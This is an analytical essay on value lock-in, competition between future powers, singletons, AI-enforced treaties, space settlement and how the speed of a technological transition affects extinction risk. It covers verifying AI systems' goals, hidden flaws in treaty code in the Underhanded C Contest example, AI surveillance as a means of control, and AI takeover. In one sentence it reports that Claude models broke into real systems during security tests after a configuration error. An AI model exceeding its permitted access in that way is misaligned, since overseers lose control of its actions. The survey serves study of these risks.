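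Carlsmith's main counterexample is a type of agent he calls a "locust", which wants only to grow and consume. Suppose that burning most of a galaxy's resources makes the next journey 1% faster. Settlers who hoped to use the galaxy would prefer not to burn it, and could agree with like-minded rivals that nobody should. A locust has no reason to agree, because it wants to burn resources. Over a billion light years, a 1% difference in speed gives it a lead of about ten million light years. The settlers could keep up only by burning their galaxies too, which would leave them with much less at the end.

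It is uncertain how often this would matter. Burning a galaxy might add almost no speed to ships already close to the speed of light, and settlers who arrived first might be able to hold their territory with few resources. Carlsmith has met people who are confident that defenders would have the advantage in space, but does not share their confidence. Locusts would also have to originate somewhere, and a listener suggested that a civilisation could forbid locust values while permitting all others. Another listener pointed out that competition might sometimes favour good values. People who keep their promises, for example, may find allies more easily.

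Carlsmith thinks good values could be at a disadvantage even without locusts. Decent agents might refuse to lie or to profit from suffering, and they might have fragile biological humans to protect. They might also stop to consider whether they were making a moral mistake, while less reflective rivals pressed ahead.

One of these handicaps, the effort of preserving values, bears directly on lock-in. An agent that doesn't mind what its successors want can skip checking them and can freely try new designs. An institution that meant to preserve its values for a million years would have to maintain archives, judges and constant tests. If these slowed its growth by 1% a year relative to its rivals, an institution that started with half the world's resources would have about a millionth of them after 1,400 years. Selection could thus work against stable values, whatever those values were.

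That calculation assumes the rivals always have unclaimed resources to expand into. Once every resource has an owner, they can gain only what the institution sells, is persuaded to give up, or cannot defend.

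## What could end competition between powers

A power that grows more slowly because it preserves its values is at a disadvantage only while rivals can turn faster growth into power. Assadi describes three conditions, any one of which could stop such rivalry from deciding the future. A world government could forbid practices that give a competitive advantage but that almost nobody wants. Several powers could agree on the same bans and hold one another to them. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each power could ignore its competitors. A singularity could either help bring about or prevent each condition.

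### World government

The sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate violence within a territory. Assadi's world government would hold that monopoly wherever humans or their successors live, so nobody could gain power by breaking its bans. Such a government would make it possible to choose the future, but it might choose badly or not at all.

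Historical evidence is mixed on whether a world government will arise. The largest political units have grown from bands to cities, empires and superpowers, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. A world government might also break up. Even if it lasted a million years, it would have ruled for at most a thousandth of the time Earth can still support complex life.

Governments might voluntarily create a global authority that ends competition between them, although today's global bodies have little power to coerce. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country that seeks nuclear weapons, but it cannot send troops. A new ideology might also unite rival powers if diplomacy fails. Assadi points out that someone in AD 600 asking which empire might unite the Middle East and North Africa would have considered Persia and Byzantium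 but not foreseen the rise of Islam.

A singularity would make conquest easier if it gave one power a large enough lead. Suppose two powers follow the same path, but one is a month ahead. If output doubles every year, the leader always produces about 6% more than its rival. In Chalmers's example of accelerating growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so a power's ability is inversely proportional to the time left before it reaches the singularity. A year before the leader reaches it, the leader is 8% more capable than its rival. A month before, it is twice as capable, and three days before, it is eleven times as capable.

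MacAskill relies on this kind of growth when he predicts that even a small lead could soon become decisive, and he expects one country or alliance to end up far more powerful than all others. But growth has to level off at physical limits, and in this example the follower would reach the same limits a month later. The leader would have to disarm its rival, or stop the rival's research, within that month. If several powers went through a singularity almost together, there might not be time for any of them to do this.

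A slower acceleration might also be enough. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. But the second change is much larger. Britain's output relative to the rest of the world's rose about 17-fold, and the same relative gain would take a country from 15% to about 75%. Reaching 95% would require a gain of more than 100-fold.

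Economic size also does not translate directly into military power. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but it has nuclear weapons and enough artillery to devastate Seoul. A country that learned to block nuclear missiles before anyone else might be able to conquer the world without being much richer than its rivals.

A dominant institution could probably afford to suppress challengers. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an extreme case in which one loyal AI watches each person. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year for each person watched. If the price fell a hundredfold, the yearly cost would be under $900. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would mainly need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival army, and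 from escaping to parts of space it did not control. They are less sure about computer security, because centralised power might be vulnerable to a single attack that would do less harm in a divided world.

### How a singleton could redirect selection

Bostrom proposes a singleton as the remedy for futures in which minds give up leisure, or even consciousness, to compete. A singleton could change which minds succeed without stopping evolution. Banning the most competitive ways of life would be simple, but it would sacrifice what they produce. Bostrom prefers to tax them and subsidise the minds whose lives we value.

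Suppose that minds without leisure increase their wealth by 10% a year, and minds with some leisure by 8%. If the two groups start with equal wealth and the first gives the second 1% of its wealth each year, both grow by 9% a year and neither displaces the other.

A single country could not protect leisure in this way for long. A neighbour that contained only the hardest workers and made no transfers would grow by 10% a year, and after 1,000 years it would have grown by a factor of about 9,000 relative to the first country. Selection among countries would have replaced selection among minds. The first country might abandon its policy long before then if its leaders foresaw this. A singleton can accept the slower growth because it has no neighbours to outgrow it.

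People who valued leisure could also pay for it themselves. Bostrom doubts that this would be enough, because faster-growing competitors might rob them or influence the laws, and their own values might drift. Anyone who wanted lives with leisure to exist in the far future would also be tempted to let others pay for them.

Distance is a harder problem for a singleton, since it might lose control of its frontier. Bostrom's solution is to send out only colonists who want to obey the singleton's basic laws and want all their successors to obey them. The checks on new minds would become stricter as technology improved, until the chance of defection approached zero. The singleton could postpone settlement until it had mastered these checks. This requires reliable control over values, which nobody has yet achieved in AI.

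A singleton might also decay from within. Assadi mentions Hanson's suggestion that firms, legal systems and software tend to rot with age, as organisms do. Newer rivals now replace the ones that fail, but a world government would have no rivals to replace it.

### Treaties that machines enforce

Groups can sometimes restrain competition without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered places. They drew lots for starting places, and each fisher moved to the next place every day. They monitored one another, so they needed no outside authority. States have done something similar by limiting chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

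Assadi explains why rational powers can still fail to agree. They may have different information about their strengths and be unable to share it safely. The United States, for instance, would find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike without revealing how to destroy them. Rival powers may also be unable to make binding promises. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war over some territory. Both would do better to divide the land 60–40 than to fight. But the larger share would make the first country stronger, and nothing would stop it from later trying to take the rest.

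Advanced technology might help with both problems. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a claim without revealing anything else, might let a country demonstrate its strength while keeping its secrets. Countries could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke a treaty. They might also jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement without further orders. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly suggest that rivals could design AI systems to pursue a compromise between their goals, and give them enough military power to enforce it.

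The rivals would first have to be sure that neither had hidden a flaw in the design. Assadi gives an example from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write harmful code that looks innocent to expert readers. In 2015, entrants wrote code for an imaginary disarmament treaty, under which a computer would check whether an object was a nuclear warhead. The winning program secretly changed how much data it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A country could then claim to have dismantled weapons it still had. The contest's judges were reading ordinary code, which is far easier to understand than the weights of a neural network.

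Some forecasters expect advanced AI systems to coordinate almost perfectly by showing one another their code. Assadi doubts this, because systems like today's may understand their own workings no better than we understand our brains, and technology may also improve deception. Inspection would also be difficult if military AI changed completely every few months, because inspectors would have to approve each new generation before the next one replaced it.

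Agreement would be easier if the powers wanted less from one another. Richer people usually care less about each additional dollar, so great wealth might make the spoils of war less attractive. Moral and political views might also converge, if better evidence settled factual disputes or careful reflection led most people to similar values. But the argument from wealth depends on human psychology, which could change. A mind built or selected to want unlimited resources would not lose interest in conquest as it grew richer.

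### Defence and the first claims in space

If defence were strong enough, competition between powers could end without an agreement. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean kept their way of life partly because farmers long had no ships that could reach them. On the mainland, farmers displaced other hunter-gatherers. MacAskill notes that earlier advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, lasted only until someone invented a better way to attack. At technological maturity, there would be no such inventions left to make. If star systems were then easy to defend, whoever owned them could keep them indefinitely.

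The time to claim them might come soon after an intelligence explosion. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate the energy needed to send self-copying machines to every galaxy within reach. If N probes of mass m leave at speed v, their kinetic energy is

E = N(γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. In one version, each probe weighs 15 tonnes and travels at 80% of the speed of light. Nearly all of its mass is a fusion rocket for slowing down, and the machine it carries weighs only 30 grams. Sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies takes about 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second. If collectors turn a third of that into usable power and half of this is lost during launch, the whole project takes six hours of sunlight.

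| Rocket for slowing down | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Sunlight needed, 30-gram machines | Sunlight needed, 500-tonne machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

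The last row relies on the expansion of the universe to slow the probes, which works only for very distant galaxies.

To collect the energy, Armstrong and Sandberg would take Mercury apart and turn half of it into mirrors and other equipment around the Sun. Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. Each batch of collectors powers the mining for the next. A batch takes five years to make and place, but the whole planet would be dismantled within 31 years.

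All of this requires fully automated industry and machines that can copy themselves from an asteroid's raw material. The 30-gram machine is a guess based on nature, where a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak. The 500-tonne machine comes from a cautious 1980 design and needs about 17 million times as much energy, so "six hours" is far from a precise forecast. But even 11,400 years is short compared with the millions of years for which values might be locked in.

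If defenders can hold whatever they claim, the first division of space largely determines who holds it in the long run. MacAskill considers several ways to divide it. If whoever reaches a star first keeps it, the groups that are most powerful when settlement begins get nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. A fairer procedure would reflect its designers' moral views, which might be mistaken. Owners could later trade stars or give them away, but the outcome would still depend heavily on the initial division.

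A power that launched slow probes early could lose territory to a rival that waited and launched faster ones. Over a million light years, a probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light would arrive about 240,000 years before one launched at the same time and travelling at 80%. Once ships were close to the highest practical speed, however, even a month's lead would last for the whole journey. The prospect of secure borders could therefore intensify competition just before ending it, because a power would permanently lose any territory it failed to claim in time.

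Long-distance launches also weaken the argument that frontier colonists will evolve to do nothing but expand. Such evolution would require many generations of colonies, each competing to found the next. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that probes could fly directly to distant galaxies, and that two or three stages would be enough to reach every accessible star. Selection would then act over few generations, although it could still favour the groups that launched the most probes at the start.

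If many independent groups rushed to send settlers in different directions without coordinating, it might also become impossible from then on for any government or treaty to include them all. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count this as a lock-in event, even though no set of values would have won.

### A lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future

Assadi combines the three conditions in a simple calculation. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three fail, its probability is at least

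P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others).

Suppose each of the three conditions has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. The chance that all three fail is then ½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5%. This is only a lower bound on the chance that competition continues, because a world government might exist and still fail to control it. If there were also a 20% chance that extinction or an AI takeover came first, the bound would fall to 10%.

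Assadi uses the 50% figures only as an illustration and does not argue for any particular numbers. The formula shows how confident someone must be to dismiss the possibility. For the bound to fall below 1% with three equal chances, each condition must have at most about a 21% chance of failing, even if the others have failed.

The conditions are also connected. Being unable to verify an AI system's goals could undermine both a world government and a treaty. If the chances of failure were 50%, 80% and 50%, the bound would rise to 20%. On the other hand, strong defence could stop anyone from conquering the world, so the absence of a world government is some evidence that defence is strong. If the chances of failure were 50%, 50% and 20%, the bound would be 5%.

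The weakest premise is that an evolutionary future becomes inevitable when all three conditions fail. Competition might continue for ever without changing what the competitors ultimately want. If the chance of an evolutionary future when all three conditions fail were only 50%, the bound of 12.5% would fall to about 6%.

### Competition that does not select values

In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012), Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilisations that begin to settle an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts care only about expanding as fast as they can. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost as competitive as the Locusts, because they too can expand at nearly the maximum speed. Even if the two divided the universe equally, the result could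 be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had all of it.

Christiano later elaborated this argument, in which patient agents copy a rival's moves and postpone their own goals. If every power did this, they would all behave alike during the race, whatever their aims. The final mix of values would then depend on the resources each power had at the start, and values could become locked in without a singleton. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this is plausible if AI systems can be easily aligned with any goal and are equally good at gaining resources for all of them.

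Competition would still select for patience, as it would among owners of capital who reinvest different shares of their income. People care most about those alive today, so many ordinary human values are focused on the near term and might already be excluded by the time patient agents competed with each other.

The effort a mind puts into preserving its values can also affect whether it wins. Suppose a cautious mind makes two successors in each generation and checks them so thoroughly that both share its values. A careless mind makes three, of which on average 80%, or 2.4, share its values. After ten generations the careless mind has about 6,300 faithful descendants, compared with 1,024 for the cautious one, but they are only about 11% of its 59,000 descendants. If only half of each generation were faithful, the careless mind would average 1.5 faithful successors and end up with fewer faithful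 descendants than the cautious one. Selection can therefore favour a moderate amount of drift, which produces new values for selection to act on.

Preserving values would probably be the greatest competitive disadvantage during a singularity, when new designs would offer large gains and nobody would have much experience of checking them. At technological maturity, a mind could copy a proven design, and error-correcting codes would keep the copies accurate using few resources. Competition might therefore change many values before they stopped affecting its outcome. An AI that stored its goals in a separate file could avoid much of the disadvantage, but today's models do not work that way.

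Even if selection continued to act on values, it could lead different populations to different results. Animals still have features that their ancestors had hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition since. The best strategy often depends on what everyone else is doing, so several arrangements can each be stable once established. Early choices could then affect which arrangement prevailed without fixing all its details.

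### Hanson's critique of lock-in

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson complains that MacAskill combines two different ways values might stop changing. An immortal power with fixed values might take over the world, or free competition in a stable environment might select the fittest values. The book's most dramatic claims concern the takeover, and Hanson finds them unconvincing.

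Hanson argues that immortality alone would produce neither a takeover nor stable values. Bacteria do not age as we do, yet they compete fiercely. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, but their values often change. Software can last indefinitely, but it too changes and decays. Lasting lock-in would therefore require a power that kept its values stable and imposed them everywhere. Hanson thinks the only scenario in the book that comes close is a single AI quickly becoming more capable than all of humanity, which he has long doubted will happen.

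Firms and nations are weaker examples than they appear, because people run them and each new generation brings its own aims. Besides immortality, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman rely on resetting AI systems to earlier states and having copies supervise one another. But software is a better comparison. A program that nobody alters will still fail when the systems around it change, and an institution of AI systems would face the same problem until technology and society stopped changing.

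Their main claim is only that lock-in would be feasible if most of the world's major powers wanted it, so Hanson's doubts about a takeover do not refute it. MacAskill's later essay describes several routes to lock-in that do not require a single AI to take over suddenly. A country might turn a modest lead into dominance, rivals might sign a treaty enforced by AI, or settlers might hold star systems that nobody could capture. The last two would not require one power to prevail everywhere. Each route has weaknesses, but together they make lock-in less dependent on the scenario that Hanson rejects.

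Hanson also sees a danger in MacAskill's proposed safeguards. MacAskill wants humanity to delay irreversible choices and reflect, perhaps for centuries, and he suggests laws to stop any one country from becoming too populous. A central body strong enough to enforce such limits might lock in its own values. Hanson guesses that values would converge much faster under such a body than under free competition. MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", that people must lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest designing institutions to resist all change except from sources that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. That would reduce the danger only if those in control could not remove the exceptions.

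### Rivals from other civilisations

Hanson's last objection is that "forever just isn't at issue here", because even a power that dominated all of Earth's civilisation would meet expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman largely accept this limit. Aliens are the main exception to their claim that a dominant institution could defend itself, because aliens might be stronger at first contact. But the definition of lock-in requires only millions of years, and they cite models in which the first sighting of another civilisation is probably billions of years away, even on assumptions that make aliens fairly common. Values that lasted a billion years would therefore count as locked in, even though they fell far short of a trillion.

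We see no sign of alien civilisations, which is some evidence that such rivals are rare. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes leaving two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from more than 2.5 million galaxies. At 99% of the speed of light, the number is nearly 17 million. If expansion is as easy as they think, few civilisations in that region can have attempted it that long ago.

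The outcome of contact would again depend on the balance between attack and defence. If nobody could capture occupied territory, each civilisation could keep its values within its own borders. Otherwise, competition would restart, and the three conditions would have to hold between the two civilisations as well as within them. Finnveden has pointed out that competition could restart every time civilisations from different planets meet. Expecting rivals might influence a civilisation long before contact, since its leaders would have reason to claim as much space as possible first.

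The expansion of the universe would eventually prevent distant powers from reaching one another. In about 150 billion years, travellers from any galaxy will be able to reach at most a few dozen of its nearest neighbours. An institution that controlled such a cluster at that point would never face an outside rival again.

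## Whether a faster transition raises or lowers the risk of extinction

An institution can preserve its values for a billion years only if somebody survives the singularity. A faster transition lowers the risk of extinction by leaving less time for a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, but raises it by leaving less time to make each new technology safe.

### The risk of waiting and the risk of each step

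Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it grows with the time spent there. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen. A step risk, of which advanced AI is perhaps the clearest example, comes from moving to a new condition and does not generally depend on how long the move takes.

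Suppose a civilisation has a 0.2% chance each year of destroying itself with weapons it already has, and must also survive five dangerous inventions. It can develop them over 300 years or over 30.

| Path | Survives the waiting | Survives the five steps | Survives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 years, 2% risk per step | 55% | 90% | 50% |
| 30 years, 2% risk per step | 94% | 90% | 85% |
| 30 years, 10% risk per step | 94% | 59% | 56% |
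| 30 years, 15% risk per step | 94% | 44% | 42% |

The fast path is safer as long as haste raises the risk of each step to no more than about 12%, six times its original level. If the background risk were only 0.1% a year, the limit would be about 7%. Whether the fast path is safer therefore depends on the background risk and on how much haste raises the risk of each step, and nobody has measured either well.

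Natural disasters contribute very little to the background risk. One estimate, based on the survival of mammal species and the record of past catastrophes, puts the natural risk of human extinction below 1 in 870,000 a year. An argument on the EA Forum is that most of the danger therefore lies in steps, since natural risks tend to be state risks and man-made ones tend to be step risks. But nuclear arsenals are a man-made state risk, because a war could start in any year that they exist. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought fast progress in computer hardware undesirable in large part because he judged the background risks low compared with the risk from AI.

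### Growing out of danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give the most developed argument that faster growth is safer. In their first model, the yearly risk δ depends only on the level of technology, A. The chance that civilisation never destroys itself is e^(−X), where X is the total risk over all time. Adding up by technology level instead of by year gives

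X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA,

where Ȧ is the speed at which technology improves. Passing through a given level twice as fast halves the time spent there, and so halves the risk from that level. If X is finite, any acceleration improves the odds. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain sooner or later, so a temporary acceleration cannot make the final outcome worse. Stopping for ever is fatal, because even a small constant risk eventually catches up with everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to its condition in 1924. Life might be safer at first, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

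This model gives no reason to expect X to be finite. Their second model does, because it treats safety as a luxury. As people get richer, they value additional consumption less and staying alive more, so they give up more consumption to reduce risk. The yearly risk rises while people are poor and falls once they are rich. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

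The result depends on a number γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing has a ceiling. In the model, long-term survival is possible only if γ is above 1, and most economic evidence suggests that it is.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world with a γ of 1.5, growth of 2% a year and a present risk of 0.1% a year. The risk peaks in about 25 years, and civilisation has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. A one-off risk of slightly more than 1% from the jump itself would cancel the gain.

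To survive in this simulation, people must also spend or forgo at least about 70% of their potential consumption for the sake of safety a century after the peak. In 2020, Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on preventing existential catastrophe, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the true effort, because it leaves out what people forgo through regulation. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing this risk would be justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even without counting future generations.

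Greater wealth may also fail to reduce the risk of extinction if rivals fear one another. In an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader objected that a country afraid of conquest may build dangerous weapons even if its consumption is high. If so, growth would reduce the risk only alongside treaties or strong defences that could end competition between powers.

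### When haste makes each step worse

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also model step risks, by making the yearly risk proportional to Ȧ^ζ. If ζ is 1, each invention carries the same risk at any speed, so acceleration doesn't change the total. If ζ is below 1, faster progress is safer. If ζ is above 1, inventions that arrive together are more dangerous than the same inventions arriving one at a time. Going ten times as fast then multiplies the total step risk by 10^(ζ−1). In the five-invention example, the break-even point of 12% per step corresponds to a ζ of about 1.8.

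Good safety policy can make faster development less dangerous. Monitoring sewage for new diseases, for example, costs the same whether one risky biological experiment is under way or ten, so it protects more people per dollar when the experiments run at the same time. With the simulation's parameter values, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk for any ζ below 5 once people are already paying for safety. But the model assumes that all safety measures work like sewage monitoring. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that many do not, since every laboratory needs its own protective equipment, and they conclude only that the effect of speed on step risk is ambiguous.

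In a new version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". But if risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiment, there can be a finite speed beyond which growing faster is more dangerous. That speed might be 3% a year or 30%, so the result is good evidence against stopping growth for ever but little evidence about the risk of compressing a century of progress into a decade. The business writer Web Smith, who quotes the paper's passage on this limit in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), draws the broader lesson that slowing down usually makes civilisation less safe.

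### How much risk is worth taking

Other economists ask how much risk of extinction people should accept for the benefits AI might bring. In the first model in Charles Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of killing everyone each year it is used. In this model, people should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. This threshold is the growth rate divided by the risk. For an average American, a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption.

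At γ = 1 and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, consumption has to rise 55-fold before the figure reaches ten. The best plan is then to run the AI for 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, the best plan is never to start. At γ = 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, the best plan is to stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

In his second model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt the technology. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting.

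| γ | 10% annual growth | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

If wellbeing has an upper limit, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, but longer lives justify a much larger one. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would consider the chance of extinction far worse, and would accept lower risks than those in the table. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a similar sensitivity to γ in a model where the risk of extinction rises with consumption.

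Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, concentrates on longer lives. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeded, and medicine kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately would therefore lengthen the average remaining life if

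(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any x below about 97%.

Waiting could reduce the risk, however. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. He expects the most useful safety work to happen just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can study the system itself. He therefore advises reaching that point quickly and then pausing for some months or years before full deployment, but warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

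These conclusions concern people who are already alive. Someone who cares mainly about the survival of civilisation could accept the same facts and want a far longer delay. Suppose that launching today carries a 20% risk of extinction, and that safety research cuts this risk by a tenth each year. Under Bostrom's assumptions, about 2.5% of the people alive today die each year, and a delay of less than a year gives them the longest lives. If the aim is instead to maximise the chance that civilisation survives, the only reason not to wait is the background risk of extinction. If that risk is 0.1% a year, the best delay is about 29 years, which raises the chance of survival from 80% to 96%. But at the present rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 1.8 billion people would die during that delay.

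Bostrom notes in an online version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that he had also planned to analyse the question from the second point of view but left it for later. In 2003 he argued that, from that point of view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

His models also imply that the old and the sick should want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy do. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, is an exception. In *full speed ahead* he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances, and he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. The disagreement is more about the size of x and how much a delay could reduce it than about how to value a life.

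Competition also limits how long a country can pause. If a leading country is a month ahead of its nearest rival, it can spend at most a month on extra safety work before it loses the lead, unless the rival agrees to wait too. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. Better safety techniques might then tempt them to launch sooner, without reducing the overall risk.

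### Faster technology and slower institutions

The argument that growth reduces state risk assumes that everything speeds up together. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that human decision-making would not keep pace. If the century after 1925 had run ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

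People would still think and talk at their present speed, and election cycles and court cases would take as long as they do now. It would be like living through the century at its actual pace while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that rapid progress would make serious mistakes more likely and that people should prepare for the hardest decisions in advance, but they do not claim that rapid progress would be worse overall.

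Military planning has the same problem. An OpenAI paper on international security describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast from 2030. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles and depend on staying hidden. Before the last submarine first went to sea, sensing technology would already be 50 years beyond what planners had expected at the end of that submarine's service life. A country that could no longer hide its submarines might fear a surprise attack and prepare to launch its other missiles more quickly. Progress in sensing would then have raised the yearly risk of war, even if the country had become richer.

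Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a mathematical example of how speeding up technology but not safety can be fatal. The yearly risk is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, which shrinks as 1/(1 + t)² however fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total risk over all time is 2, and the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 14%. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5 instead, the total risk is infinite and the chance of survival falls to zero.

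Whether safety research would progress at its own pace, however fast AI advances, depends partly on how much of the work machines can do. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's automated researchers made progress in reducing alignment failures, but a simple configuration error let Claude models break into real systems during security tests. Safety research might accelerate along with other research while people still make elementary mistakes in running the systems.

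Governments seem less likely to keep up. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI's opportunities rather than its risks drove many political decisions in 2025 and 2026. This is one insider's impression, but it fits with what Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue more broadly, that governments spend far less on preventing catastrophe than even their ordinary cost-benefit rules would justify. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe policy failure could reverse their result if it lasted long enough.

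### Whether the danger would end

Hurrying through a dangerous period makes sense only if a safer one follows. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", and the philosopher Derek Parfit and Ord have also argued that the danger is unusually high now but could be temporary. Anyone who thinks the current risk is high and still hopes for a long future has to believe that the risk can fall.

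Thorstad objects that people have mostly asserted that we live in a time of perils without arguing well for it. According to an online *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he considers Aschenbrenner's early model the best argument available but rejects its assumption that consumption drives the risk. He argues that technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks, and that the model gives no strong reason to expect those to fall. In the later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the risk depend directly on technology, which they believe answers his objection.

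It answers that objection, but their result still requires that spending can reduce risk faster than new technology increases it. Otherwise, people could make themselves safe only by giving up nearly all consumption. The assumption is plausible for pandemics, where vaccines and better ventilation are known to work. It is harder to defend for superintelligence, because nobody knows what spending would reduce the risk.

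Survival in the model also depends on continued growth. With the values in the simulation, if technology grew as a power of time instead of exponentially, survival would be possible only if the power were greater than five. The resources that settlers gain by spreading through space grow only with the cube of time. If growth ended when the economy was a trillion times its present size, the yearly risk in the simulation would settle at around 1 in 160,000. Civilisation would then have an even chance of lasting another 110,000 years, far short of the millions of years that lock-in requires.

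Technological maturity would end the step risks that come from new inventions, since no important ones would be left to make, but the weapons already invented would remain. To remove the state risks as well, a civilisation would need a way to keep people from using those weapons, such as a singleton or a very reliable treaty. Settling other stars would protect it against a disaster on one planet, but not against an enemy that could follow.

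Nazaretyan and Panov think survival also depends on restraint. According to Nazaretyan's hypothesis of techno-humanitarian balance, the more powerful a society's technology becomes, the better its members must control their aggression for it to last. Societies that fail destroy themselves or their surroundings, so the survivors are those that learned restraint in time. Panov extends this to other planets, concluding that any civilisation that got through its singularity would be unusually restrained.

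The hypothesis is hard to test, because we can always describe a society that survived as having had enough restraint. Testing it would require a measure of restraint that did not depend on whether the society survived. The hypothesis also relies on societies learning from disasters, such as a neighbour's ruin or a war that kills millions, but nobody can learn from a disaster that leaves no survivors. If people need a generation to absorb each lesson, compressing a century of change into a decade would leave time for very few lessons.

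Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, start from research on cities, whose output and energy use grow faster than their population. Such growth would reach infinity in a finite time, so a city needs major innovations at ever shorter intervals to avoid collapse. If the intervals were 40, 20, 10 and 5 years, and each innovation took eight years to develop, the city would get through the first three crises but not the fourth. Wong and Bartlett propose that a planet-wide civilisation would behave like one huge city and eventually face "asymptotic burnout", when crises arrive faster than it can innovate. If it understood this in time, it could give up growth for stability and wellbeing, which they call "homeostatic awakening".

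AI could postpone burnout by speeding up innovation, if institutions could put the new ideas to use. Burnout and awakening are also not the only possible outcomes. World population once followed a curve that rose toward infinity, but growth slowed because families chose to have fewer children, without a collapse or a collective decision to change course.

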